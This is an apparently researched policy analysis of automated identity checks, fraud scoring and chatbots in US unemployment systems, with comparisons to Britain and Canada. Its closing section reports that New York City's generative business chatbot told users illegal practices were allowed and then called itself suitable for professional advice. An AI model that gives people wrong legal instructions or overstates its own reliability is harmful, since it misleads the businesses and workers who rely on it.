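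The software has since improved a great deal. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them strongly. An agency benefits from such improvements only if its contract requires the supplier to update the software. The gap in false matches remains. One algorithm that Grother presented in June 2026 falsely matched two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana.

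NIST's tests of missed matches use airport immigration photos and high-quality portraits. They measure the algorithm well, but not the effects of the claimant's phone, document or lighting at home. The best evidence on those effects is a field study by GSA and university researchers, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024). In it, 3,991 people across the United States photographed their own IDs and faces with their own devices, and each person went through five commercial products in random order. The researchers, who gave the products animal names, counted every rejection of a genuine user, whichever step caused it.

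| Product | Genuine users rejected | Groups outside the error bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None reported |

The researchers resampled their participants 1,000 times to measure how much group rejection rates varied by chance. They then set one margin around each product's overall rate and called the product inequitable if any group fell outside it. These margins were wide. Badger's ran from 6.4% to 22.2%, so it could have rejected a group about 50% more often than average and still counted as treating it fairly. Only 576 participants had the darskest skin tones, and three other products came close to their upper limits for that group. "None" in the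 table is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. Hedgehog had no outlying group mainly because it rejected everyone so often.

The overall rates are uncertain too. The study left out people who abandoned it, who may have been less comfortable with the technology, so the true rates could be higher. They could also be lower, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so couldn't try again in better light after a failure, as real applicants can. The study also didn't measure how many fraudsters each product would have let through, so a low rejection rate could simply reflect lax checks.

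Small tests can't settle whether face matching works less well for some groups. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* describes a test of the government's own system on 148 volunteers, which found a 0.7% rejection rate and no significant differences between groups. If each volunteer tried once, that is a single rejection, which is encouraging about the system as a whole but provides almost no evidence about differences between groups.

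### What a pass rate counts

Some identity-checking products reject 10% or more of genuine users, even though some face matchers miss fewer than 1% of genuine pairs. Most of this difference is probably because applicants must pass several steps, and some fail at each one. If four steps each pass 95% of honest applicants, and failures at each step are independent, only 81% pass all four. An agency that wants fewer wrongful rejections may therefore gain more from a better document checker than from a better face matcher.

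Even an imperfect check can improve access. About 70% of users got through the IRS's identity check with ID.me, up from about 40% under the old system. These figures support replacing the old system, although the two systems had different users in different years. They don't give a rate of wrongful rejection, because the 30% who failed the new check included thieves and people who gave up as well as honest people it rejected.

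ID.me's reports to Oregon show how much the pass rate depends on the choice of denominator. In August 2021 a manager at the company sent the state a summary of people who had started the check between March 8 and July 26 (Hildenbrand, 2021, *OED <> ID.me Verification Report*). It gave a "true pass rate" of 61.6% to 64.8%. The report's counts reproduce both ends of that range and also yield two lower rates.

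| Who is in the denominator | People | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| Those who passed or failed, without known or suspected fraud | 2,649 | 64.8% |
| The same, with suspected fraud included | 2,787 | 61.6% |
| Everyone except known fraud, including those who abandoned the check | 3,193 | 53.8% |
| Everyone who started | 3,803 | 45.1% |

None of these is simply right. The first depends on ID.me's own judgement of who was a fraudster, and the last counts every thief as a failure of the service. The claims were also unusual, because at that stage Oregon was sending ID.me only PUA claims that other tools had already flagged.

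### Oregon's study

Oregon extended the check to all new regular UI claims on September 29, 2021. A month later it paused to find out whether some groups were having more trouble than others, which few agencies did. The Oregon Employment Department's *Potential Disparate Impacts of ID.me for Unemployment Insurance Claimants in Oregon* (2022) covers 10,656 claimants from that month. By November 3, 49% had completed the check.

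| Group | Claimants | Completed by November 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 or under | 358 | 28% |
| Aged 36 to 40 | 1,333 | 53% |
| Weekly benefit of $157 to $251 | 3,097 | 40% |
| Weekly benefit of $652 or more | 2,578 | 60% |
| Filed by telephone | 2,008 | 38% |
| Filed online | 8,242 | 52% |
| Spanish speakers | 203 | 34% |
| English speakers | 10,412 | 50% |
| African American | 226 | 42% |
| Asian | 174 | 53% |
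| White | 5,642 | 53% |

The gaps by age and pay are larger than the gap between Black and white claimants. An investigation limited to racial bias in the face matcher would have missed them.

However, these rates measure completion, and claimants who had not completed a check had not necessarily failed it. Some had filed only days before the count. Another 2,311 finished later, bringing the total to 71%. The department did not publish the later figures by group, so a group with a low rate may only have been slower. Some of those who did not finish were surely thieves, and they may have stolen identities from some groups more than others. Race is also missing for 38% of claimants. The department said the data did not show causation.

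The department then chose 468 claimants from groups and counties with particular difficulties and interviewed 130 of them by telephone. Of these, 24 described a technology barrier, 20 found the process difficult or confusing, and 14 gave up before trying a video call. Another 23 had not tried or did not know about the requirement, and 29 had gone back to work. Half of the Spanish speakers described a technology barrier. The interviews suggest that many people needed a clearer notice or a working phone more than a fairer algorithm, but they cannot show how often face matching failed because the department had no separate category for it.

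### The reported reduction in improper payments

State agencies had good reason to want these checks, because a thief who has bought someone's details also needs a convincing document and a matching live face to pass them. In the inspector general's survey, 22 of the 24 agencies whose contractors used face matching said that the contractors had reduced improper payments, including fraud. The checks probably stopped at least some fraud.

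But the answer does not show how many honest claimants were wrongly rejected. A check that blocked half of all claims at random would cut improper payments by about half, and every agency using it could truthfully report a reduction, but it would also block half of the honest claimants. To tell a good check from a random one, an agency has to find out who the blocked people were. The agencies were also judging a tool they had chosen themselves, during a period when the temporary programmes most exposed to fraud ended. The survey is good evidence that agencies saw a benefit, but it does little to establish how large the benefit was or how much claimants were harmed.

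### When the queue grows

An agency can tolerate many automated failures if the people who fail reach a competent person quickly, so it needs to know how many will fail. ID.me put the failure rate at 10% to 15%. In Oregon, 739 of the 1,904 flagged claimants who had passed by August 2, 2021 (39%) had done so on a video call. Flagged claims are harder to verify than most, but an agency that had planned for 15% would have been badly short of staff.

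Suppose 100,000 people apply each week and 30% of them need a 15-minute call. A team of 150 people who each spend 30 hours a week on calls can handle 18,000 of those 30,000 calls, which leaves 12,000 applicants waiting. After four weeks, 48,000 are waiting, which is more than two and a half weeks of work for the whole team.

This team can keep up if no more than 18% of applicants need a call. At 15% there is hardly a queue, and at 30% the queue grows every week until the agency hires another 100 people or applications fall. A modest error in forecasting this share can therefore make a tolerable service unusable. Real queues stop growing sooner, partly because people give up, which makes the average wait look shorter.

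Something like this probably explains why most of ID.me's state programmes had waits of more than four hours in April 2021. The company later said it regretted the waits and had hired more staff. It called the problem "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud", according to CyberScoop's *ID.me misled IRS on processing times for identity verification, congressional investigators found*. Fraud may well have made the queues longer, since thieves who fail the automated check can also ask for a call. An agency that expects a wave of fraud should allow for those calls when it decides how many staff it needs.

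### Designing a check that people can finish

Unlike an ordinary call centre, an agency can decide how many people enter its queue. With the staff in the example, it could send 60,000 applicants a week through the new check and keep the queue stable. It could start with the riskiest claims and handle the rest through its older process. Oregon expanded its check in roughly this way, from a pilot of 150 claims to about 15,000 flagged ones and then to everyone.

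The timing of the identity check also matters. In a survey of online benefit applications, 21 put identity proofing before the application and 11 put it inside, according to Biometric Update's *Challenges remain in effective digital ID management for public benefits, report says*. Someone who fails a check before the application never becomes an applicant, so the agency's figures on abandoned applications leave them out. The National Employment Law Project recommends letting people finish the application while the identity check is pending, with a plain notice of what they still have to do. The agency can hold the payment until the check is complete, and it has a record of everyone who is stuck, so it can call them.

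Before restarting the check, Oregon added automated calls in English and Spanish, including a reminder to anyone who had not finished within two weeks. It later planned to lend out phones with cameras at its job centres. Both measures are cheap and address what people had said in the interviews, but the department did not report whether completion rates rose.

A real non-digital option has to work for someone who cannot or will not use a camera. ID.me began offering checks at UPS stores, but the National Employment Law Project found that workers still had to use a computer kiosk there. That helps people without a phone but does little for people who struggle with computers. Oregon planned a process at its job centres that did not involve ID.me. The U.S. Department of Labor (2024) describes a wider scheme in which states offered government-run checks online and in person, including after the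 Hawaii wildfires and Hurricane Beryl in Texas. In Arkansas and Hawaii, people could use a post office. Adding post offices gives better coverage than job centres alone, which are hours away in some areas. People who are ill or have no transport still need to be able to verify their identity by telephone or post.

Non-digital identity checks can still be rigorous. Staff can inspect the document itself, and they can accept an expired driving licence because it still shows who the holder is. Fatima and colleagues suggest checking documents against motor vehicle records where states allow it. NIST's current guidelines also let agencies reach IAL2 without biometrics, according to *What is NIST IAL2?*, an explainer by the digital identity company SpruceID.

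An agency can also measure wrongful rejections directly and fairly cheaply. It could ask 1,000 claimants who have already proved their identity to staff in person to complete the online check on their own phones. Every final rejection in that group would be wrongful, and if the rate were about 10%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The agency should include enough young, low-paid and Spanish-speaking claimants to compare them with everyone else, and require the supplier to record which step each person failed. People who can get to an office may differ from those who cannot, so the test would probably underestimate the rate slightly. The agency could still use the result to estimate, before sending anyone a notice, roughly how many video calls to expect.

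## Scoring claims for fraud and acting on the score

Fraud-scoring software compares a claim with other claims and with outside records, adds up the warning signs, and flags the claim if the total is high enough. People who face an identity check know they have something to prove, but claimants usually can't see fraud scoring and may not find out that their claim was flagged until a payment doesn't arrive.

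### From shared details to a flag

Criminals who claim with stolen identities need somewhere to receive mail and money, so they tend to reuse addresses, phone numbers, bank accounts and computers. Fraud software checks for this reuse. California's main tool came from Thomson Reuters, the information company that bought Pondera in March 2020. According to EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* for 2022, the tool checks for home, email and IP addresses (which identify internet connections) shared by several claimants. It also maps claims to find unusual locations and checks for invented employers. It could not check for shared bank accounts in the usual way, because EDD paid benefits onto debit cards and did not offer direct deposit.

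The software also compares claimants with outside records, such as lists of prisoners and dead people. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which the privacy group sent to the Federal Trade Commission, also names social media, credit reports and housing records as sources the software uses.

State law lets EDD keep the exact rules confidential, but an invented example shows how such a score works. Suppose a claim gets 30 points if more than five claims share its address, 20 if more than five share its internet connection, and 60 if its Social Security number belongs to a prisoner. The software flags any claim with 50 points or more. If six farmworkers rent rooms in one house and apply over its wifi, each scores 50 and is flagged. Both signs come from the six living together, so they aren't separate evidence of fraud. Raising the threshold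 to 60 would stop the software from flagging the farmworkers, but it would then also miss a thief who files six claims from a rented house.

The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021) describes how EDD had to choose which suspicious claims to stop paying in September 2020. One analysis found 26,000 suspicious addresses with more than 555,000 claims. A second found 10,000 addresses with 250,000 claims, and EDD stopped payment only on those. The address with the most claims had more than 1,700, too many for one household.

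The shorter list missed some obvious fraud. Auditors looked at three addresses that EDD had left alone and found one with more than 80 claims. EDD could not verify the claimant's identity for more than 70 of them, yet 12 others were still active, and EDD had paid over $300,000 on them. But addresses on the longer list averaged only about 21 claims each, which could mean a fraud ring or a large apartment block where claimants left out their unit numbers.

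A match with prison records looks more conclusive, since prisoners are not available for work. In 2016, 35 states were comparing claims with state prison data. California was not, and it later estimated that it had paid $810 million to about 45,000 claimants whose details matched those of inmates. The match can still be wrong if the person has been released or the record is out of date. In the federal audit sample described earlier, states had confirmed that only 20% of the money paid on prisoners' numbers was fraudulent.

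### A flag does nothing until someone attaches an action to it

An agency can respond to a flag by having an employee review the claim, asking for a document, holding the next payment or freezing money it has already paid. The most severe response is to let software issue a finding of fraud, as Michigan's MiDAS system did before the pandemic. A mistaken flag can cost an honest person nothing or a month's rent, depending on the response.

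Until late July 2020, EDD's software produced daily reports of suspicious claims, and two employees stopped payment on them by hand. Each of the six reports that auditors checked listed more than 1,000 claims. That left the employees less than a minute per claim, so they probably caught few of the software's mistakes and certainly let fraudsters draw money while they worked through the list. EDD then sensibly automated the stop, but any error in the rules would now affect claimants directly.

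The first large failure came two months later and involved debit cards. In mid-September Bank of America, which issued EDD's cards, sent the agency a list of more than 309,000 accounts that the bank believed were fraudulent. EDD agreed on 271,000 of them, added 73,000 of its own and told the bank to freeze all 344,000. Freezing an account is harsher than stopping payments because the claimant also loses access to benefits already paid. Legitimate claimants soon told reporters that they could not pay their bills or feed their families.

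In early October EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000 accounts, again without any analysis to support the decision. The bank did not comply, citing its legal duty to prevent fraud, and wanted EDD to verify each claimant first. An outside consultant rated 72,000 of the accounts as low risk, but by December 10 EDD had verified only about 7,500 people. At that pace it would have needed about two years to clear the low-risk group alone.

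EDD also had no complete list of the frozen accounts. When a legislator asked who had frozen them, its director described the freeze as part of the bank's fraud protection and did not mention EDD's instruction. The agency had frozen hundreds of thousands of accounts with one list, but it could release them only one person at a time. It could have identified this limit beforehand by asking how many people its staff could verify in a week.

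### The claims California stopped in December 2020

On December 26, EDD stopped payment on a much larger group of claims. It had hired Thomson Reuters that month to screen nearly every claim from the pandemic. News reports and official documents give different totals, mostly because they count claims at different stages.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims screened | 9.7 million |
| Claims flagged as potentially fraudulent | 3.5 million |
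| Flagged claims that EDD had already disqualified | About 1.9 million |
| Claims on which EDD stopped payment | 1.4 million |
| Claimants told to verify their identity | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Claims later confirmed as legitimate | 600,000 |

The 3.5 million figure, which TPG Online Daily took from a state announcement, therefore includes many claims that EDD was no longer paying. Subtracting the 1.9 million already disqualified leaves 1.6 million, not 1.4 million. CBS News put the number disqualified at nearly 2 million, so rounding explains some of the gap, but perhaps not all. The 1.4 million includes more than 150,000 claims that EDD stopped over other questions of eligibility. The Legislative Analyst's Office discusses the remaining 1.1 million or so, which include the 600,000 legitimate claims.

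EDD gave no warning before suspending payments. It announced the suspensions in a tweet and would not say how many people would have to verify their identity, according to KTVU's *California EDD suspending unemployment checks it considers high risk*. Claimants were supposed to verify their identity through ID.me, which until then had checked only people making new claims. LAist reported that EDD began sending the ID.me links in batches on January 6. For the first 11 days, even claimants who had their documents ready could not restart their payments. Most of the legitimate claimants went several weeks without money.

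EDD could have avoided the 11-day gap by having the links ready before it stopped the payments. This would not have reduced accuracy or required buying anything new.

### The people who never answered

At least about 55% of the 1.1 million flags were wrong, because 600,000 of those claimants proved to be legitimate. The true share is probably higher, since there is good evidence that not all of the other 500,000 were fraudsters.

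On February 18, 2021, EDD reported what had happened to the 1.1 million people so far, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. About 409,000 had verified their identity. Another 454,000 had never opened the email, 71,000 had given up or failed, and 10,000 were partway through. EDD knew or suspected fraud in 67,000 cases.

Six weeks after the first links went out, 690,000 people had not yet verified themselves. Treating them all as fraudulent would have been wrong for about 190,000 of them, more than one in four, because the number confirmed as legitimate later rose from 409,000 to 600,000.

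Some of the 500,000 who never cleared themselves were surely honest. Some had probably gone back to work or, as with the unanswered requests in EDD's regular programme, used up their benefits. Others may have missed the email, or thought an unexpected request for a selfie and a driver's licence was a scam. Thieves were probably more likely to stay silent than honest claimants, but the known and suspected fraud in February came to only 6% of the group. The share of flags that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 55% to more than 90%, and the public figures do not narrow that range.

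EDD nonetheless told the auditors that it regarded disqualifications for failing to respond as evidence that it had deterred fraud.

### How a small error rate produces mostly wrong flags

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly wrong flags when fraud is rare, as in the earlier hypothetical case, so California's result doesn't show that the software was hardly better than a coin toss. The result would be the same if 5% of 10 million claims were fraudulent and the software caught every one. Nobody knows the true share, and perfect detection is a generous assumption.

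| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Legitimate claims | 600,000 | 8,900,000 | 9,500,000 |
| All claims | 1,100,000 | 8,900,000 | 10,000,000 |

The software would have wrongly flagged 600,000 of 9.5 million legitimate claims, or 6.3%. It would have classified 94% of all claims correctly, but most of its flags would have been wrong. EPIC describes the tool's accuracy as 46%, which is the largest share of its flags that could have been right, although a salesperson could truthfully advertise the same performance as 94% accurate.

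The calculation is rough because EDD had already disqualified many of the screened claims. Removing the 1.9 million flagged ones leaves 7.8 million. If 500,000 of those were fraudulent, the software wrongly flagged about 8.2% of the legitimate claims, which doesn't change the conclusion. If 5% of 10 million claims were fraudulent, the software could have wrongly flagged at most about 0.6% of legitimate claimants and still been right on nine out of ten flags. That would have been a tenfold improvement.

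The software's critics tend to overlook that the 1.9 million claims may have been fraudulent. If all of them were, only 600,000 of 3.5 million flags, or 17%, are known to have been wrong. But EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic over missing documents or similar failures, so many of the 1.9 million may also have belonged to honest people.

An agency can infer little about fraud in one group from the fraud rate in another. The governor's strike team found fraud in as few as 0.2% of the applicants whose identities staff had checked by hand, according to CalMatters (2023). Those applicants were mostly in the queue because of small mismatches in their details, so fraud was probably much more common among the claims flagged in December. The finding should still have worried EDD, because it was evidence, three months before the mass stop, that a large group of suspicious-looking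 claimants could be almost entirely honest.

### The defence

EDD had serious reasons to act. Congress had just extended the federal benefits, and a spokeswoman told Lookout Santa Cruz that the agency ran the extra screening as those payments approached. EDD had already paid $19.5 billion on the claims it was stopping for identity checks, or about $16,000 per claim. The month before, nine district attorneys had publicly complained about fraud from prisons, and the state's prosecutors recommended Thomson Reuters for the job.

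Nancy Farias, who became director in 2022, told CalMatters that EDD had taken other states' advice to be aggressive and set its filters "on the high end". She accepted that some honest people "did get caught up" and that clearing their claims took a while. The auditors' evidence supports part of this defence, since EDD's earlier, gentler methods had let a lot of fraud through. But it justifies a low threshold for flagging claims better than it justifies stopping payment without warning. An agency that deliberately sets a low threshold has more reason to choose a mild action.

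Officials also cited the amount of fraud they had prevented. In February 2022 Farias told legislators that the state had stopped $120 billion of attempted fraud in two years, according to KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022). EDD later put the figure at $125 billion. Thomson Reuters claimed that its own tool had stopped $60 billion, according to Miller, a journalist at Government Technology.

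EDD later credited the Thomson Reuters tool with $10.5 billion for 2020 and 2021 together, about a sixth of the company's $60 billion. EDD's total for all tools was $42 billion rather than $125 billion, but the lower figure leaves out ID.me, which may account for much of the difference. The company's figure is harder to explain. Multiplying all 3.5 million flags by the $16,000 or so already paid on each stopped claim gives about $57 billion, which may be roughly how the company reached it. If so, the company took credit for stopping claims that EDD had already disqualified and claims from 600,000 honest people.

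Even the lower figure probably includes some honest people. The assessment lists 703,378 "fraud claims prevented" by the tool in 2020, though EDD used it for less than a month that year. Of the 1.4 million claims stopped that December, about 800,000 were never confirmed as legitimate. The two numbers are close, so EDD appears to have again counted as fraudsters most of the people who did not respond.

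A tool's owner can settle such doubts by putting real numbers in the four inner cells of the table above, which statisticians call a confusion matrix. EDD's assessment explains what a confusion matrix is and why it matters, but publishes no error rates. It reports that the tool has all eight features on an industry list, including a risk score for each claimant and street-level pictures of their homes, but a tool could have all eight and still be wrong most of the time.

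EDD indirectly admitted in its *Fraud Tools Assessment* for 2023 that the tool had affected legitimate claimants, by reporting that it and Thomson Reuters had recalibrated the rules in January 2022 to affect fewer of them. But the assessment still relied on a review of data from January 5, 2022 or earlier, so it could not show whether the recalibration had worked. The number of claims that EDD credited the tool with stopping fell from 247,220 in 2021 to 50,725 in 2022 and 21,837 in the first 11 months of 2023. Fraud certainly declined when the temporary programmes ended, and better rules may also have lowered the number, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

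Part of the difficulty was that some details of the rules were proprietary, and EDD said it would ask for new contract terms so that it could examine them. But an agency can measure errors without seeing the vendor's rules. It can draw 1,000 flagged claims and 1,000 unflagged ones at random and have staff investigate each until they reach an answer, by telephone and home visit if necessary. The unflagged sample is needed to find fraud that the software missed. Federal guidance now asks states for something similar. A passage in MuckRock's *Benefits fraud detection system studies* tells them to analyse whether their tools "correctly identified fraud or incorrectly flagged claimants".

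In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office advised legislators to reject the governor's request for tens of millions of dollars to keep the anti-fraud contracts. Its analyst, Chas Alamo, argued that the main risk had ended with the temporary federal programme. Farias thought it was dangerous to assume that identity theft was over. Both arguments had merit, but a published error rate would have helped the legislators more than either.

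### Three ways to respond to a flag

The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks EDD should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying them. That would have protected many honest claimants, but EDD would also have paid thieves for another month. Another option is to keep paying until staff finish reviewing the claim.

The table compares the three for California's 1.1 million flags. It assumes that the 500,000 unconfirmed claims were all fraudulent, which favours stopping payments at once. It also assumes that everyone was still claiming the average benefit of $282 a week. Honest people whose payments stop wait four weeks to get them back. With a warning, two-thirds of honest people verify themselves in time, roughly the share that had done so by February 18. A staff review takes eight weeks.

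| Response | Paid to fraudsters after the flag | Withheld from legitimate claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | $0 | $680 million |
| Warn, then stop after 30 days | $560 million | $230 million |
| Pay until staff finish the review | $1.13 billion | $0 |

On these assumptions, a warning spares honest people a $450 million interruption in payments but gives criminals $560 million. The two amounts are not equivalent, because the agency eventually repays most of what it withholds but recovers little of what it loses to fraud. However, a late payment can cost a family more than the amount delayed if they are evicted while waiting.

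The comparison changes if many of those who never answered were honest. If half of them were, stopping payments at once withholds $960 million from legitimate claimants, while a warning costs only $280 million in fraud. EDD could not have known whether many were honest, because it had not measured the error rate of any of its tools.

California had also accidentally tried something like the third response. Between April and August 2020, EDD removed a stop on claims with identity problems because it wrongly believed other safeguards would catch them. It paid $490 million on 93,000 claims whose owners later proved their identity, and more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 whose owners did not. So about 55% of these claims were legitimate, about the same share as in December. But the unconfirmed claims cost about $13,000 each, and the confirmed ones about $5,300.

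The simple table above may therefore mislead, because it assumes that fraudsters and honest people draw the same amount. The main reason for the gap was probably backdating. Most of the 77,000 claims received money only for weeks before they were filed, and one received almost $22,000. An agency that pays while it reviews should therefore pay the current week's benefit and hold back any lump sum. Honest claimants would still have money for food, and the agency would lose a few hundred dollars to a fraudster instead of many thousands.

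It also need not treat every flag alike. Suppose 350,000 of the 400,000 flagged claims with the strongest evidence, such as dozens of claims at one small house, were fraudulent. If EDD had stopped those 400,000 at once and warned the other flagged claimants, it would have lost about $170 million to fraud and withheld about $260 million from legitimate claimants. Each figure is well below the one for the worst uniform response, and their sum is lower than the total for any of the three. This split is hypothetical, but EDD had the means to make one, because the tool gave each claimant a risk score and a consultant had already sorted the frozen debit cards by risk.

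Sorting the claims would not have taken long either. Michael Horowitz, who chaired the federal committee overseeing pandemic spending, told CalMatters that officials had set up "a false choice" between paying immediately and spending a week matching data. He was describing checks before payment in spring 2020, but his point applies even more strongly to December. By then EDD had been paying some of the claims for months, so spending a few more days ranking them would have added little to the loss.

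### A British model that refers claims to staff

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions takes milder action when it flags possible fraud. The first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, normally takes about five weeks to arrive. People who cannot wait can ask for an advance, which they repay out of later payments. A machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules written by staff, flags advance requests that may be fraudulent. An employee then decides whether to pay.

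In February 2024 the department tested whether the model treated groups of claimants differently. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department released the results under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported them that December. The department had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion, and it withheld which groups fared worse. It nevertheless judged the model reasonable and proportionate to use, partly because a person makes the final decision, and was still using it at that point.

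A statistically significant disparity may be small, and groups may differ in how often they commit fraud. Comparing how often the model flags honest people in each group would be more useful, but outsiders cannot do this without the withheld details. Even so, the department had gone further than EDD, whose assessments include no error rates for claimants, either overall or by group.

Having an employee make the decision helps protect honest people from being refused, provided the employee has time to look at the evidence and is free to disagree with the model. It does less to prevent delay. People ask for an advance because they have no money for the next few weeks, so approval after three weeks comes too late. The department could limit that harm by setting a deadline of a day or two for each review and paying a small part of the advance whenever staff miss the deadline.

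## Answering the public with chatbots

In spring 2020, claimants whose payments hadn't arrived found it nearly impossible to reach anyone who could tell them why. The Illinois Department of Employment Security's *AI Chatbot & Telephony Agent* (2021), an entry for a technology award, describes calls rising from about 3,000 a day to as many as 70,000 within weeks. Staff could answer about 1% of them. Agencies turned to chatbots to handle some of the unanswered calls. About three-quarters of US states were deploying chatbots in 2020, according to *Chat with Us* (2020) by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers.

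### Scripted and generative chatbots

Most chatbots in 2020 were scripted, meaning that staff wrote the answers in advance and the software only chose among them. The Texas Tribune's *More than a third of state agencies are using AI* (2024) describes one at the Texas Workforce Commission, the state's unemployment agency, where users typed questions in their own words and the software returned the prewritten answer that seemed to fit best. A generative chatbot instead composes a new answer each time, usually after retrieving passages from the agency's web pages.

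A scripted chatbot may give an answer that belongs to another question or is out of date. For example, after Congress began to require documents for PUA, a prepared answer about self-certification would have misled everyone who received it until somebody edited it, though one edit would have fixed it for everyone. A generative chatbot can give a wrong answer even if every page it draws on is correct, and the next person to ask may get a different answer, so staff can't find the errors by reading through a list of prepared answers.

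Neither kind of chatbot decides claims, but either can cause someone to lose a benefit. For example, a Californian who works for one week might ask whether to certify for the next. If the chatbot gives a prepared answer about returning to work permanently, the claimant may stop certifying and lose the payments. A generative chatbot might give another claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal. A third claimant might have a locked account, which a general answer can't fix, and be unable to find a way to reach a person. In all three cases, the agency's file shows only a missed step, which looks like the claimant's mistake.

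### What Texas and Illinois launched

The Texas Workforce Commission announced its chatbot, Larry, on April 1, 2020 (*TWC Launches New Chat Bot for Unemployment Insurance Claims*, 2020). The contractors Accenture and Amazon Web Services had helped set it up in four days, according to NASWA, the association of state workforce agencies. Illinois worked with Google and the technology company Presidio on its chatbot. The first version answered common questions whose answers were scattered across the department's website, and the second added PUA and an after-hours telephone service.

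| | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Time to launch | 4 days | 14 days |
| Early use | 4.8 million questions from 1.2 million people | 3 million web inquiries in two weeks |
| Later total | 21 million queries by March 2023 | 6.5 million conversations by 2021 |
| Share passed to staff | None given | None given |
| Accuracy | None given | "More than 90%", without a method |
| Effect on claims completed | None given | None given |

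The early Texas figures come from RTInsights' *States Deploy Chatbots to Meet COVID Demands*, and the rest from the agencies and NASWA.

These launches were quick partly because the first versions did little. According to the Texas Workforce Commission's *AI in the Workplace* (2024), Larry started with the 20 most common questions about unemployment insurance. One knowledgeable person can check 20 answers in an afternoon. Levitz's *Chatbots* (December 2020), guidance for unemployment agencies, similarly recommended handling 15 to 20 questions very well and giving people a clear path for everything else. A small scripted chatbot was therefore one of the few tools of the period that an agency could launch in a week and still check properly.

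Public health agencies moved just as fast. Washington State's Department of Health accepted an offer from Microsoft to build chatbots that answered common questions about the virus. Microsoft says a team without technical training in the state's Snohomish County built one with no extra budget. As evidence of its success, the company reports that the chatbot answered thousands of inquiries, with automatic translation into five languages, but does not report how many of the answers or translations were correct.

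### Why "questions handled" is a poor measure

The Texas figures average four questions per person. People may have had four different questions, or they may have asked one question four ways because the first three answers didn't help. People who gave up are also counted as handled.

In a count from February 2022, the most common message that users wrote to Larry in their own words was "I need to talk to someone", at 17%. A request for the number to reach a human was also in the top five. Users could request a callback through Larry, which would let them speak to a person if the call came. In July 2020, Illinois moved its call centres to a callback-only system so that it could serve callers in order (Illinois Department of Employment Security, 2020). Neither agency's account of its chatbot gives the waiting time for a callback.

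Illinois's volume figures are also hard to reconcile. The department reports an average of 300 conversations a minute, which would produce 6.5 million in about 15 days, yet it gives 6.5 million as the total more than a year after launch. Perhaps the average covers only busy periods. The department also estimates that the chatbot saved $140 million compared with hiring contract staff, and that it did as much work as 4,000 people would in a year. But the state was never going to hire that many people. A better argument for the chatbot is that most callers would have had no answer without it.

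The 90% accuracy figure has a similar weakness, because it is unclear how anyone measured it when the department lists performance analytics among the features it hoped to add eventually. Quantiphi's *Enhancing Unemployment Claims Support with a Rapid Response Virtual Agent*, a company's account of the same project, puts accuracy at 94%, also without giving a method. Even at 90%, 6.5 million conversations would include about 650,000 failures. Most of those were probably harmless, but a count of conversations doesn't show how many involved a serious error, such as a wrong deadline, rather than a minor one, such as a wrong office address.

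U.S. Digital Response (USDR), a nonprofit that helps governments with technology, looked for evidence that unemployment chatbots reduced calls. *Known results* lists figures for four states: 90% of questions solved for Colorado, and volume for the other three. USDR points out that such figures leave out people who were confused by the chat or never got an answer.

Agencies would have learned more from three other measures. The first is the share of correct answers on a test set. Staff collect perhaps 300 real questions, write down what a correct answer must contain, and grade the chatbot before launch and after every change in the rules. If it gets 90% right, the margin of error is about three and a half percentage points. Questions about deadlines and certification need a higher pass mark than questions about office hours.

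The other two are claims completed and repeat calls. An agency could show the chatbot to a random half of visitors for two weeks, then compare how many in each half complete their claims and how many call within seven days. This costs almost nothing, and if the chatbot works, the results would support the agency's budget request better than a count of questions would.

A test set is most useful if staff answer the same questions, because a chatbot that is often wrong may still do better than staff on the telephone. Canada's tax agency, for example, introduced a scripted chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. When federal auditors tested it five years later, Charlie was right 33% of the time, as CJME reported. The agency's call centre staff were right 17% of the time on general questions about individual tax, and just over 54% of the time on business tax or benefits, according to the Office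 of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres*.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the auditors asked Charlie only six questions. It answered two correctly, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 5% to nearly 80%. Other public AI tools got five of the six right, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. The agency has since moved Charlie to a generative system, which scored about 90% in tests before release.

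### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a generative chatbot for business owners in September 2023, using Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 city web pages. It is the best documented case of a government chatbot giving people wrong instructions, though it wasn't an emergency purchase.

Reporters tested New York City's chatbot in March 2024. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for the third. Officials kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked, the chatbot said it was suitable for professional business advice.

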